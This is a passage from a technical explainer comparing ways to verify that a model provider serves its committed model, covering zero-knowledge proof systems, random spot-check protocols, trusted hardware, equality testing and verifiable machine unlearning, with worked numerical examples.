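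The ratio would be worse in a network made mostly of fully connected layers, because they use each weight only once per input. A convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image, but the weight is hashed only once.

Polynomial commitments, which zkCNN uses, avoid the repeated hashing because the provider commits to the weights only once per version. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports measurements for VeriLoRA, a system that proves steps in the fine-tuning (further training) of language models. Committing to the base model's weights took between 156 and 554 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, opening the weights then took about 11.5 seconds per step, whether the input was 64 or 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Each new version therefore takes the provider some minutes of extra work, and opening the weights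 adds a roughly fixed time to each proof.

### ZKML: choosing the shape of the grid

Kang and colleagues had a program that translated TensorFlow Lite models into circuits. Chen and colleagues, including Kang, extended that program into ZKML, a compiler that also determines the circuit's layout. ZKML supports 43 kinds of layer, enough for language models and recommendation systems as well as convolutional networks.

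The arrangement matters because the number of rows in halo2 must be a power of two. If a circuit needs one row more than a power of two, the number of rows doubles and the proving time nearly doubles. Adding columns can reduce the number of rows, but each column adds work. There are also several ways to write each operation. For a long dot product, for instance, the circuit can add the partial sums with a separate gate or carry a running total from row to row.

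ZKML first measures how long basic operations take on the provider's hardware. It then simulates many layouts, estimates the proving time of each and picks the fastest. For a small version of the language model GPT-2, it chose 13 columns and 33.5 million rows. The search took about three minutes, while Chen and colleagues estimate that running a proof for every layout would have taken more than twelve days. For VGG16, the chosen layout cut the proving time to 637 seconds, from 1,474 with a fixed grid of 40 columns. Having a choice of gates sometimes helped even more. Without the extra gates, a recommendation model took 860 seconds to prove instead of 34.

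ZKML proved a full-size MobileNet v2 on 224 × 224 images in 1,226 seconds. Verification took 18 milliseconds, compared with seconds in the earlier work, mainly because ZKML used a different polynomial commitment, KZG. KZG needs a trusted setup, but one setup serves all models. ZKML used an existing setup with more than 75 participants, which is safe if at least one of them destroyed their secret. With a commitment that needs no trusted setup, verification took 3.3 seconds and the proving time hardly changed.

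Quantisation did little harm. Accuracy on three image classifiers changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

On VGG16, ZKML took 584 seconds, more than six times zkCNN's 88.3 seconds, on hardware chosen to resemble zkCNN's. Chen and colleagues write that ZKML proves models of a given accuracy faster, but they compare zkCNN's time for VGG16, which has 15 million parameters, with ZKML's 52.9 seconds for a ResNet-18 that has only 281,000. Protocols designed for one kind of network remain much faster on that network. Lu and colleagues likewise report a 41.4-fold speed-up over Mystique on ResNet-101. A provider can still gain from ZKML if it has a small, accurate network that no specialised protocol supports.

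Memory limits the size of the models this approach can prove. The largest model that ZKML could handle with less than a terabyte of memory was the small GPT-2, which has 81 million parameters and took about an hour to prove.

### ZKTorch: folding many proofs into one

*ZKTorch*, by Chen, Tang and Kang, breaks a model into "basic blocks" such as additions, matrix products and table lookups, and proves each with a protocol made for that operation, instead of using a single large circuit. Its compiler also rewrites the model to use blocks that take less work to prove. For example, model files represent GELU, a common activation function, as eight operations, which the compiler replaces with one lookup.

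A large model produces many thousands of these small proofs. To avoid sending them all, ZKTorch uses *accumulation*, which combines several claims of the same form into one. Suppose the prover claims that 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both sides add ten times the second claim to the first:

- left factor: 2 + 10 · 4 = 42
- right factor: 3 + 10 · 5 = 53
- product: 6 + 10 · 20 = 206

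But 42 · 53 is 2,226, not 206, because multiplying the two sums also produces cross-terms. The protocol therefore uses a looser equation,

x · y = μ · z + e,

which has an extra factor μ and an error term e. An original claim has μ = 1 and e = 0. For the combined claim, μ is 1 + 10 = 11, so e has to be 2,226 − 11 · 206 = −40.

The prover must send the cross-term 2 · 5 + 4 · 3 − 6 − 20 = −4 before it learns the random number. The verifier multiplies this by the random number, 10, and gets −40, the error the equation needs. If the prover had claimed that 4 · 5 = 21, the combined product would be 216, and the equation would need an error of −150. The prover would have had to send −15 in advance, which is the right value only if the random number is 10. It has practically no chance of guessing a random number from a 254-bit field.

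In the real protocol these numbers are commitments, which the verifier can add and scale without opening. After all the folding, the verifier checks the final equation once for each type of block.

Mira, the accumulation scheme on which ZKTorch builds, adds one new proof at a time to a running total. ZKTorch can also combine two running totals, so the prover can combine proofs in pairs. A thousand proofs then need ten rounds instead of 999 consecutive steps. For ResNet-50, this cut the proving time from 12,313 to 6,271 seconds and the verifying time from 1,013 to 63 seconds. The compiler's rewriting shrank the proof from 200 megabytes to 85 kilobytes.

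This ResNet-50 reads full 224 × 224 images, so its result is the closest to what the clinic would need. One answer takes an hour and three quarters on a 64-thread server with four terabytes of memory. The other image models take longer:

| Model | Input | Proving time | Verifying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 image | 1.7 hours | 63 seconds |
| RetinaNet, which locates objects | 800 × 800 image | 14.7 hours | 20 minutes |
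| 3D-UNet, which outlines kidneys and tumours | 128 × 128 × 128 scan | 6.6 days | 4 hours |

3D-UNet has only 19 million parameters, fewer than ResNet-50's 25.6 million. ZKTorch also proved LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in just 44 minutes, but on an input of a single token. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a proof takes. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, and the proof must account for every intermediate value. Each additional pixel in a scan therefore adds to the computation, even if the network is unchanged.

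Checking the proof takes the clinic much longer than rerunning ResNet-50 would, since an ordinary processor runs the model in well under a second. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for one block of a language model, where checking the proof took 0.18 seconds and recomputing the block took 0.09 seconds. A user who has the weights would do better to rerun the model, but the proof is worthwhile for the clinic because the weights are secret.

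ZKTorch also differs from Kang and colleagues' design in that the provider has to repeat part of the setup for every retrained version of the model, because ZKTorch's fast protocol for convolutions processes the weight matrices during setup.

### Which layers cost the most

The times for whole networks don't show how long each layer takes. In *Benchmarking CNN Components in EZKL*, Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues timed single layers in EZKL, a widely used open-source compiler that also builds on halo2. They used a 14-core workstation with 125 gigabytes of memory and inputs about the size of CIFAR-10 pictures.

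| Layer | Constraints | Proving time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 19,072 | 1.8 s | 0.8 GB |
| ReLU | 96,256 | 5.2 s | 1.5 GB |
| Average pooling | 1.9 million | 83 s | 26 GB |
| Batch normalisation | 2.1 million | 137 s | 42 GB |
| Max pooling | 2.3 million | 261 s | 52 GB |
| Convolution | – | out of memory | over 125 GB |

The table is not a fair ranking of the operations, because the layers had inputs of different shapes and the largest circuit has 120 times as many constraints as the smallest. Comparing the two kinds of pooling is more informative, since max pooling took three times as long as average pooling with only 23% more constraints. The time for batch normalisation matters less in practice, because a provider can merge this layer into a convolution, as Kang and colleagues did.

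Convolutions used the most memory. None of the single convolution layers fitted in memory, although small networks with two convolutions did. Akor and colleagues attribute this partly to how they wrapped the single layers for testing and partly to the networks shrinking the image early on.

The small networks also suggest that a model is easier to prove without pooling. One network instead shrank the image by moving its convolution kernels two pixels at a time, and it took 70 seconds and 11 gigabytes of memory to prove. Two networks with average pooling took about 290 seconds and nearly 60 gigabytes. A fourth, with ReLU and max pooling, ran out of memory. Akor and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, but the fastest network used ReLU after both of its convolutions, so max pooling is a more likely cause.

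These results are specific to EZKL. The non-linear functions took most of the time in Mystique, and the sumchecks took most of it in zkCNN. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured six provers and likewise found that no single type of work dominates in all of them. In its measurements, moving data never took more than 8% of the proving time, but some proofs could not run on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. DeepProve, a prover for language models, also needed 60 gigabytes of ordinary memory for an input of 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

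### Language models

Language models consist mainly of large matrix products, which suit sumcheck. zkLLM, published in 2024, combines sumcheck with lookup arguments and runs on a graphics processor. For a model with 13 billion parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens, it took 803 seconds and produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Later measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model vary widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 48 seconds for one layer with a refactored version of the public code, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. The refactored code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after the weights had changed. A provider could not use such code to show which version of its model it runs.

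All these times are for a single pass through the model, and a chatbot makes one pass for every token it writes. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds to prove one pass of GPT-2. Newer systems prove a whole generated text at once, which avoids proving the growing context again for each token. DeepProve proves up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, and zkAgent needs about 0.3 seconds per token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists its largest and fastest result from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one graphics processor. The paper takes this figure from the company's blog and did not test it. If the figure is correct, proofs for language models are now fast enough for conversation. ZKTorch still takes hours to produce a proof for one full-size image.

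### The systems side by side

| System | Year | Model | Input | Hardware | Hidden | Proving time | Verifying time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | 2021 | VGG16 | 32 × 32 image | CPU | weights | 88.3 s | 59 ms | 341 KB |
| Mystique | 2021 | ResNet-50 | 32 × 32 image | two machines, 32 GB each | weights | 336 s | 336 s, online | 1.27 GB |
| Kang and colleagues | 2022 | MobileNet v2, 79.2% accuracy | 192 × 192 image | 128 threads, 1 TB | weights and image | 2,457 s | 10.27 s | 6 KB |
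| ZKML | 2024 | VGG16 | 32 × 32 image | 32 threads, 256 GB | weights | 637 s | 10 ms | 12 KB |
| ZKML | 2024 | MobileNet v2, full size | 224 × 224 image | 64 threads, 512 GB | weights | 1,226 s | 18 ms | 18 KB |
| zkLLM | 2024 | language model, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | one A100 graphics processor, 40 GB | weights | 803 s | 2.4 s (7 billion parameters) | under 200 KB |
| ZKTorch | 2025 | ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 image | 64 threads, 4 TB | weights | 6,271 s | 63 s | 85 KB |

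Only the two VGG16 rows are for the same network and image size, and they come from different machines. The ResNet-50 rows are not comparable because ZKTorch's image has 49 times as many pixels as Mystique's. The MobileNet rows are for networks of different widths. Two of the times also exclude the time needed to link the proof to a published commitment. Kang and colleagues' proof would take about twice as long with the weights hashed, and Mystique needs another 646 seconds for each new user. The zkLLM row can't be compared with any of the others because it is for a different kind of model on a different kind of processor.

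## Must every answer be proved?

ZKTorch takes an hour and three quarters to prove one answer for a full-size photograph. A company that reads thousands of scans a day cannot prove every answer at that speed, but it may need to prove only a few. The clinic could wait until the company has committed to its answers, then demand proofs for a random sample. The company doesn't know in advance which answers the clinic will pick, so it risks being caught each time it sends a wrong one.

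The clinic must choose which scans to check after the company has answered, because a company that knew the choice in advance could run the committed model on those scans and anything it liked on the rest. The order also mattered in the earlier polynomial check.

### Deposits and contests

Kang and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol in which the customer and the server each stake a deposit with an automated escrow service. The customer sends K inputs per round, and proving one answer costs Z.

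1. The customer deposits 2KZ and the provider deposits βKZ, where β is a number of at least 2 that the two sides agree on.
2. The customer gives the escrow service hashes of the inputs and sends the inputs themselves to the provider, which checks them against the hashes.
3. The provider returns all K answers without proofs. The customer gives the escrow service a hash of each input joined to its answer.
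4. Until the round ends, the customer may contest any K₁ of the answers.
5. The provider must then prove the contested answers. If it cannot, it loses its whole deposit. If the proofs are valid and match the hashes, the customer pays 2K₁Z, and both sides get the rest of their money back.

The provider loses as much money for a missing proof as for a wrong answer. Otherwise, the provider could blame a crashed server whenever the clinic happened to pick an answer it couldn't prove. An honest provider spends K₁Z on the proofs and receives twice that, so it doesn't lose money when the clinic contests its answers.

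In the third step, only the customer supplies the hashes of the answers, so a dishonest clinic could hash an answer that the provider never gave, contest it and win the deposit. The provider could prevent this by signing its answers, or by checking the answer hashes as it checks the input hashes.

At the paper's cloud prices, Z is about 17 cents for the smallest MobileNet. With 1,000 images in a round and β = 2, each side deposits about $333. If the provider answers 5% of the images with a cheaper model, and each answer normally costs it no more than the 0.15 cents that Google charges, it saves at most 7.5 cents. A single random contest has up to a 5% chance of finding a wrong answer, so the expected loss is as high as $17. A provider that cares only about money would not take that risk, but one that wants to hide a faulty model might.

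The deposits are very large compared with the sales they protect, so the protocol suits expensive answers better than cheap ones. At Google's price, 1,000 images bring in only $1.50. Kang and colleagues also want the provider's deposit to be large relative to KZ/p, where p is the fraction of answers that the customer contests at random. If the customer contests 1%, β would have to be well above 100, and the deposit for those 1,000 images would exceed $16,000. The protocol assumes that neither side stops responding or gives up money just to hurt the other.

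### How many answers to check

Let p now be the fraction of the provider's answers that are wrong. One random check misses the wrong answers with probability 1 − p, and N independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. To keep this below some small number δ, the customer needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5% and δ = 5%, this gives 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so 59 checks are enough. For p = 1%, it gives 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the customer needs 299. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p checks.

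The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so the clinic needs 299 checks whether it has sent ten thousand scans or ten million.

Kang and colleagues give larger numbers than these because they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of estimating a proportion. It divides the 5% risk equally between estimating too high and too low, which leaves 2.5% for missing a cheat, the only mistake that matters here.

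| Wrong answers | Checks for a 5% risk of missing them | Checks for a 2.5% risk | Number in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 72 | 72 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 146 | 183 |
| 2% | 149 | 183 | – |
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 366 |

The paper's row for 2.5% is evidently mislabelled, because 183 is the right number of checks for 2%. The mistake is harmless, since a customer who follows the table would do more checks than necessary. The figure for 1% is two checks too low.

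The paper's cost estimate uses this last row. A million predictions at Google's price cost $1,500, and 366 proofs cost $60.96, which adds about 4%. Using 299 proofs would add 3.3%. But under the contest protocol the customer pays twice the cost of each proof, so 366 contests would add 8% to its bill, and half of that increase would be profit for the provider.

The estimate also assumes that Google's model costs as little to prove as the smallest MobileNet, which has a top-5 accuracy of only 59%. The most accurate MobileNet in the same experiments took 15 times as long to prove. If the price of a proof rises in proportion to the time, the 4% becomes about 60%. The percentage also depends on the number of images. A customer with 10,000 images pays $15 for the predictions and would still need $61 worth of proofs.

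The clinic can use random checks to estimate the rate of wrong answers, but it learns almost nothing from them about any one scan. If the provider falsifies one answer in a million, 366 checks have a 0.04% chance of finding it. The clinic can contest a suspicious result, and it should have a proof for any scan on which a serious decision depends.

The number of checks needed also depends on what counts as a wrong answer. If a smaller network names the same finding as the committed model on 97% of scans, the provider could use the smaller network throughout and run the committed model only when a scan is contested. Whenever the two agreed, it could give a valid proof of the answer it had already given. The clinic could detect the substitution only on the other 3% of scans, so it would need 99 checks for a 95% chance of doing so. The clinic would do better to make the provider commit to its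 full list of scores, not just the top finding. Two different networks almost never produce exactly the same scores, so one or two checks would probably be enough.

Measuring a model's accuracy takes many more proofs than catching a provider that cheats, because one wrong answer is enough to expose cheating, while accuracy has to be estimated from many images. Kang and colleagues calculate that the customer needs 600 proved answers to establish the accuracy to within 5 percentage points. Establishing it to within one point takes 14,979 proved answers and costs $2,495.

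### A random path through the network

Producing 59 proofs for ResNet-50 with ZKTorch would take a very large server more than four days. Three schemes from 2026 therefore apply the same idea within a single answer. The provider commits to the *trace*, the full record of the values the network computed to reach its answer, and then opens or proves only some randomly chosen parts of it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, describes the simplest of the three. The provider has published a commitment to its weights. For each answer, it also commits to the trace using a Merkle tree, which hashes the values in groups, then hashes those hashes, and so on until one hash remains. To open a single value, the provider sends it with the few other hashes the user needs to recompute that final hash.

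The user then checks a random path from the output back to the input. The user starts at one output and asks the server for its value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The user recomputes the output from the previous layer's values and the weights, and compares the result with the value the server gave. The user then picks one of the previous layer's values at random and checks it in the same way, repeating this until the path reaches the input, which the user already knows.

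Checking a path through every layer is more reliable than checking a few isolated values, though the latter would be simpler. In the experiments, two related models computed almost the same values in their early layers and differed mainly in the late ones, so an isolated check in an early layer would usually pass even if the server used the wrong model.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the user took 12.44 milliseconds to check a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. By comparison, zkLLM's prover took more than six minutes on the same machine.

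The security depends on the assumption, called trace separation, that two models whose outputs differ substantially also differ in many of their internal values. The paper tested this with two versions of ResNet-18, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths for each, the two versions differed measurably on every path. The same was true of the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, although that test covered only 25 sequences. In another test, an attacker who knew the chat model's weights tried to construct a matching trace by numerical optimisation, but failed on all 3.5 million paths.

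A provider that cheats more carefully is much harder to catch. Suppose the last hidden layer has the values (2, 1, 0, 3), and the output weighs them by (1, −1, 2, 1), which gives a score of 4. A dishonest provider wants a negative score, so it changes the second value from 1 to 9 and commits to the result. The score becomes 2 − 9 + 0 + 3 = −4. The check on the output passes because the claimed values do give −4. Only checking a path through the second value reveals that the previous layer doesn't produce a 9, and a random path goes through that value one time in four.

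In a layer with N values, the chance of detection is 1/N, and the paper acknowledges that a single path can't guarantee more. For Llama-2-7B, whose layers have 4,096 values, a 95% chance of detection would take more than 12,000 paths. The paper suggests that classifiers with two possible answers are safe from such attacks, since a cheater can only flip the answer. The example casts doubt on this, because changing one hidden value is enough to flip it.

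The scheme also exposes the model, since about half of each proof consists of the provider's weights. A customer that asked for enough proofs could piece together much of the network. The paper discusses adding zero knowledge, but its timings are for the version without it. The paper also offers another method for cases where a second company has the weights. Both companies run the query, and if their answers differ, a search that repeatedly halves the computation finds the step where they diverge. This works only if at least one of the companies is honest.

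### TensorCommitments

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., February 2026) describes a related scheme for language models. The provider commits to the activations by fitting a polynomial in several variables through them. This keeps the commitment small, and the provider sends only 880 bytes for each answer. The checker then chooses some layers, asks for random entries and their inputs, and recomputes those entries from the weights, allowing for rounding.

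Tampering with some layers changes the output far more than tampering with others, so the scheme ranks the layers by a score calculated from their weight matrices. Researchers originally developed this score to decide which parts of a network they could safely remove. The checker concentrates on the layers with the highest scores.

A provider that knows the ranking could confine its changes to the layers that the checker ignores, so the checker sometimes chooses at random instead. Suppose it audits a given layer with probability q and tests k random entries there, and a fraction f of the entries is wrong. It detects the problem with a probability of at least

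q · (1 − (1 − f)^k).

With q = 50%, f = 10% and k = 20, that is about 44%. More entries can never raise it above q.

In the experiments, a provider that knew the rules escaped detection in 20% of attacks when the layers to check were chosen purely at random, and in 11% of attacks it also changed the output. When the choice strictly followed the ranking, the provider always escaped detection but changed the output in only 4% of attacks. The ranking therefore protects the output better than it protects the computation. A customer who mainly worries about paying for skipped work should prefer more randomness.

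For LLaMA2-13B, proving took 98.6 milliseconds, about 1% of the time the model needed to answer, and checking took 12 milliseconds. Baser and colleagues report that the scheme detected 96% of the attacks they tried. It detected 99% of the cases in which a provider skipped layers, but only 90% of those in which the provider rounded the weights to four bits, which is the cheat a provider trying to cut costs would most likely choose.

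The commitments need a trusted setup. The checker also needs the model's weights to recompute the entries. A company that rents out an open model can easily meet this requirement, but the clinic would need an auditor whom its provider trusted with the weights.

### FlashProve-Next

The provider can also keep its weights secret during random checks by proving the selected parts in zero knowledge instead of revealing them. In November, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presented such a system for language models. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rules. It records the trace of the computation while serving a request and commits to the trace afterwards. A random challenge then selects blocks of the computation, with a higher chance of selecting those that require more work, and the provider proves that each selected block is correct.

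The system's guarantee of catching a provider applies only if a large part of the work is wrong, by default at least half. Each random draw then hits a bad block with a probability of at least 1/2, and k draws all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. When the challenge comes from a hash, a provider can retry in secret, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. With 105 draws, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

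The provider needs 105 draws from each of three pools, 315 in total. One pool covers processing the request, another computing the answer, and the third choosing each word. With a single pool, a provider could cheat by computing a short answer to a long request entirely with a model that is cheaper to run, and still stay far below the threshold. For example, if the request has 10,000 tokens and the answer 500, the answer accounts for only about 5% of the work.

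The check needs fewer draws if the customer supplies the randomness. The customer records the provider's commitment when the answer ends and only then reveals a random seed. This gives the provider far fewer chances to retry, so 51 draws from each pool are enough for an error of about one in two million.

At the default threshold, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 draws and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money make most of the computation wrong, and supports this with measurements on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Rounding its weights to four bits made 68% of the work wrong when Song judged each block separately, and 100% when he also counted blocks that depended on wrong ones.

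One exception is a trick that Song calls prefix collapse, in which the provider sets the internal values for the request to zero above a certain layer. He estimates this could save about 70% of the work of reading the request, while as little as 4% would count as wrong. He excludes it from the system's guarantee because he considers it too exotic to be likely. But a provider that had studied the proof system would know about it, and nobody has measured how badly it harms the answers.

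FlashProve-Next checks the model in the floating-point form that the provider serves, not a quantised version. It allows each operation a rounding error up to a published bound. It therefore assumes that the provider's software stays within these bounds, but in one common PyTorch configuration the errors were up to 39 times the bound. Errors above the bound make an honest provider's proofs fail, but they don't help a dishonest provider cheat.

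The proofs are still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, one proof with 153 draws took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer, and checking the 8-megabyte proof took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song therefore proposes proving at most 1% of the answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. The provider must still record the trace of every answer, which lowered the throughput of a larger model by 1% to 13%. The formal argument that this faster prover keeps the weights secret is also unfinished.

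### Trusted hardware

Some processors can provide signed evidence of which program they are running. The provider loads its software into an isolated part of the chip, which even the owner of the machine cannot read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them, the clinic can compare that hash with the provider's published commitment. The program can then sign each answer with a key that never leaves the isolated part.

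The network runs at nearly its normal speed, because the chip doesn't have to turn every multiplication into an equation. According to measurements that Song cites, Nvidia's H100 loses 2.9% of its throughput in this mode when it handles 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handles one at a time. The weights stay secret from the clinic, and the clinic gets evidence for every answer instead of only for a sample of them.

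In return, the clinic has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to physical attacks and to leaks through timing or power use. Someone who extracts a signing key can forge evidence for any model without the clinic being able to detect it. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. It may still be a reasonable choice for the clinic, since its provider would have to defeat the chip's protection just to save a little on computing.

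### Comparing outputs with a reference

All these methods need the provider's help. Without it, a customer can only study the answers. A systematic way to do this is *model equality testing*. The tester sends the same questions many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. The mid-2024 audit of companies serving Llama models compared outputs this way.

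The test evaluates answers collectively, so it is weak against a provider that cheats only occasionally. Suppose the true model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 40% of the time. If the provider always uses the substitute, a standard test needs about 94 answers each from the provider and the true model to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider uses the substitute for one request in five, its rate of "yes" answers falls only to 56%, and the test needs about 2,400 answers from each, about 25 times as many. This agrees with the finding Song cites that such tests fail when a provider substitutes 20% of the answers or less.

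Asking many questions also helps, because differences too small to detect in one answer add up over hundreds. But the tester always needs reference answers, which someone has to produce with the right weights. An image classifier normally gives the same scores each time it processes the same image, so anyone who has the weights can skip the statistics, run the classifier on the scan again and compare the scores. For the clinic, an auditor would have to do this.

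### Choosing between the routes

| Route | What it catches | Cost to the provider | Does the checker need or see the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every answer | any wrong answer | minutes or hours per answer | no |
| Proofs of random answers | 1% wrong answers, with 95% probability after 299 checks | the same, but only for the sample | no |
| Random path | all the substitute models tested, but only 1 in N careful forgeries | milliseconds | sees part of them |
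| TensorCommitments | 96% of the attacks tested | 1% of inference | needs them |
| FlashProve-Next | answers with at least half of the work wrong | 103 times inference | no |
| Trusted hardware | any other program, unless someone breaks the chip | 3% to 15% of throughput | no |
| Model equality testing | frequent substitution | none | needs them, or reference answers |

The proofs that need very little computation save some of it by giving up the secrecy of the weights, which most of the earlier systems were designed to protect. These proofs are useful mainly for open models, whose users often have the weights but not the hardware to run them.

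If the weights must stay secret, the choice is between trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs of a random sample. The two also work well together. The hardware would cover every scan with little overhead, and a few random proofs each month would show whether the clinic could trust its signatures. A provider with a stolen signing key could still falsify one answer, but its risk of exposure would grow if it did so repeatedly.

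## Why does a proof of unlearning not show which model is served?

Trusted hardware and proofs of randomly chosen answers can show that the company's answers come from the weights it committed to. But they don't show the hospital that withdrew its patients' images whether those images still influence the weights. Deleting the image files doesn't remove their influence, because the network has already learned from them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that particular records no longer influence it.

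The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without the records. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that British and American regulators have said a company must retrain or delete the model to comply with a deletion request. A method called SISA makes retraining faster. It splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the model after each slice. To delete a record, the company retrains only one shard's model, starting from the slice that contained the record. This is about 2.5 to 4.6 times faster than retraining from scratch.

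Approximate methods change the existing weights instead. In *amnesiac unlearning*, the company saves how much each training record changed each weight, then subtracts the unwanted record's changes. Traces of that record remain because it also affected how later records changed the weights. Another method reverses training on the unwanted record to increase the model's error on it.

### The same weights with or without a record

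Suppose a model has a single weight, the average of its training records. The records 2, 4 and 6 give a weight of 4, and so do 2 and 6 alone. Nobody can tell from the weight whether the company deleted the middle record.

Exact coincidences are less likely in a neural network, but a dishonest company can construct near ones. Training proceeds in small batches, and each batch moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from its records. The company can search for a batch without the unwanted record that would have moved the weights almost the same way as the real batch, then claim to have used it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes this forging attack and concludes that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for example by restricting the training process. However, *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu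 and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result that exact forgery is infeasible under certain conditions, even if the company chooses the batches freely.

The model's answers are even easier to fake than its weights. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a filter that detects queries containing the supposedly deleted records. For these queries, the filter returns scores saved from a record of the same class that was not in the training data. The model doesn't change. For requests to delete a whole class, they retrained only the network's last layer. These methods fooled output-based tests about 97% of the time.

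Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal values of the old and new models instead, and their test rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But a test that looks for changes can miss an honest deletion that causes none, just as deleting the 4 from 2, 4 and 6 leaves their average unchanged. The test also examines the model that the company submits, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether customers get their answers from that same model.

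### Proving the procedure

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022, revised 2025), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues have the server, here the company, prove that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure. This proof replaces inspection of the result.

A proof of the deletion step alone would not be enough, because the server could have trained the original model dishonestly. The server could also delete a record in one round and add it back in the next. The protocol therefore covers the model's whole history. In each round the server either trains on new records or unlearns old ones, and then publishes four hashes:

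- the state, meaning whatever the unlearning method has to remember, such as the stored weight changes
- the model
- the training set
- the deleted set, which lists every record unlearned so far

The server adds a SNARK that connects these hashes to the previous round's. After a training round, the SNARK shows that the agreed training procedure produced the new model and that the deleted set is unchanged and contains none of the new records. After an unlearning round, it shows that the agreed unlearning procedure produced the new model and that the server moved the requested records from the training set to the deleted set. Both sets start empty and no round can leave a record in both, so they never overlap.

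For evidence that its record is no longer in the training set, a hospital therefore only needs to check that the record is in the deleted set, which is usually much shorter. The server hashes a fixed starting value together with the first deleted record, then hashes the result together with the second, and so on. It gives the hospital the hash computed just before the hospital's record was added, along with the hashes of all later records. The hospital recomputes the rest of the chain and compares the final hash with the published one.

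### Three rounds with four records

In the earlier averaging model, the records are a = 2, b = 9, c = 4 and d = 6. The server trains on a, b and c. Then b's owner asks it to delete b, and after that d arrives.

| Round | Action | Training set | Deleted set | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | train on a, b, c | a, b, c | empty | 5 |
| 2 | unlearn b | a, c | b | 3 |
| 3 | train on d | a, c, d | b | 4 |

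The public sees only the hashes and the proofs. In round 2, the hash of the deleted set is the hash of the starting value and b, so b's owner can recompute it directly.

Suppose the server tries to add b back along with d in round 3. The proof must compare the new records with the deleted set, which contains b, so the server cannot complete the proof. It also cannot empty the deleted set first, because a training round must leave that set's hash unchanged. If it claims the set was already empty after round 2, the hash of the empty set won't match the hash it published.

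Someone has to keep checking these proofs after b's owner loses interest. Eisenhofer and colleagues rely on either an honest majority of the users or an auditor the users trust.

### What the theorem covers

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. Here the attacker is the server, which produces a series of hashes and proofs, names a record and claims to have deleted it in some round k. It wins if all the proofs pass and the record left the training set in round k but is back in it at the end. Because the training sets are hidden, the game uses an *extractor*, a procedure that recovers the data from any server able to produce valid proofs. By the theorem, the server has only a negligible chance of winning if the SNARK is secure and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

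This game includes no queries to the model. The server in the example could follow all three rounds honestly, but keep the round 1 model and answer every query with 5 instead of 4. Its hashes and proofs would be identical to an honest server's, so checking them could not expose it. It would also lose the game, because b never returned to the training set. This cheat saves no computing, since the server still does the unlearning and produces the proof, but it would appeal to a company that wants to keep the old model's accuracy.

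Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that users need assurance that the server answers with its most up-to-date model, and call this problem "related to, but independent of" unlearning. They suggest proofs of inference as a solution, citing vCNN, ZEN, zkCNN, Mystique and the work of Kang and colleagues.

The theorem has other limits. A record's hash depends on its exact contents and its owner, so if one pixel of one of the hospital's images is changed, the result counts as a new record and the server may train on it. The theorem also holds for any unlearning procedure, even one that adds the record to the deleted set without changing the weights. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore require the server and its users to agree on a meaningful procedure beforehand.

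### The converse, and the four combinations

A proof of inference has the opposite gap, because it doesn't cover the training data. If the newest commitment is to the weight 4, a valid proof shows that the server used the weight 4 to compute its answer. The server could have computed that weight from the records 2, 4 and 6, or from 9, 2 and 1, which include the deleted record. It could also skip the unlearning, commit to the old weight 5 under a new date and prove every answer against that commitment.

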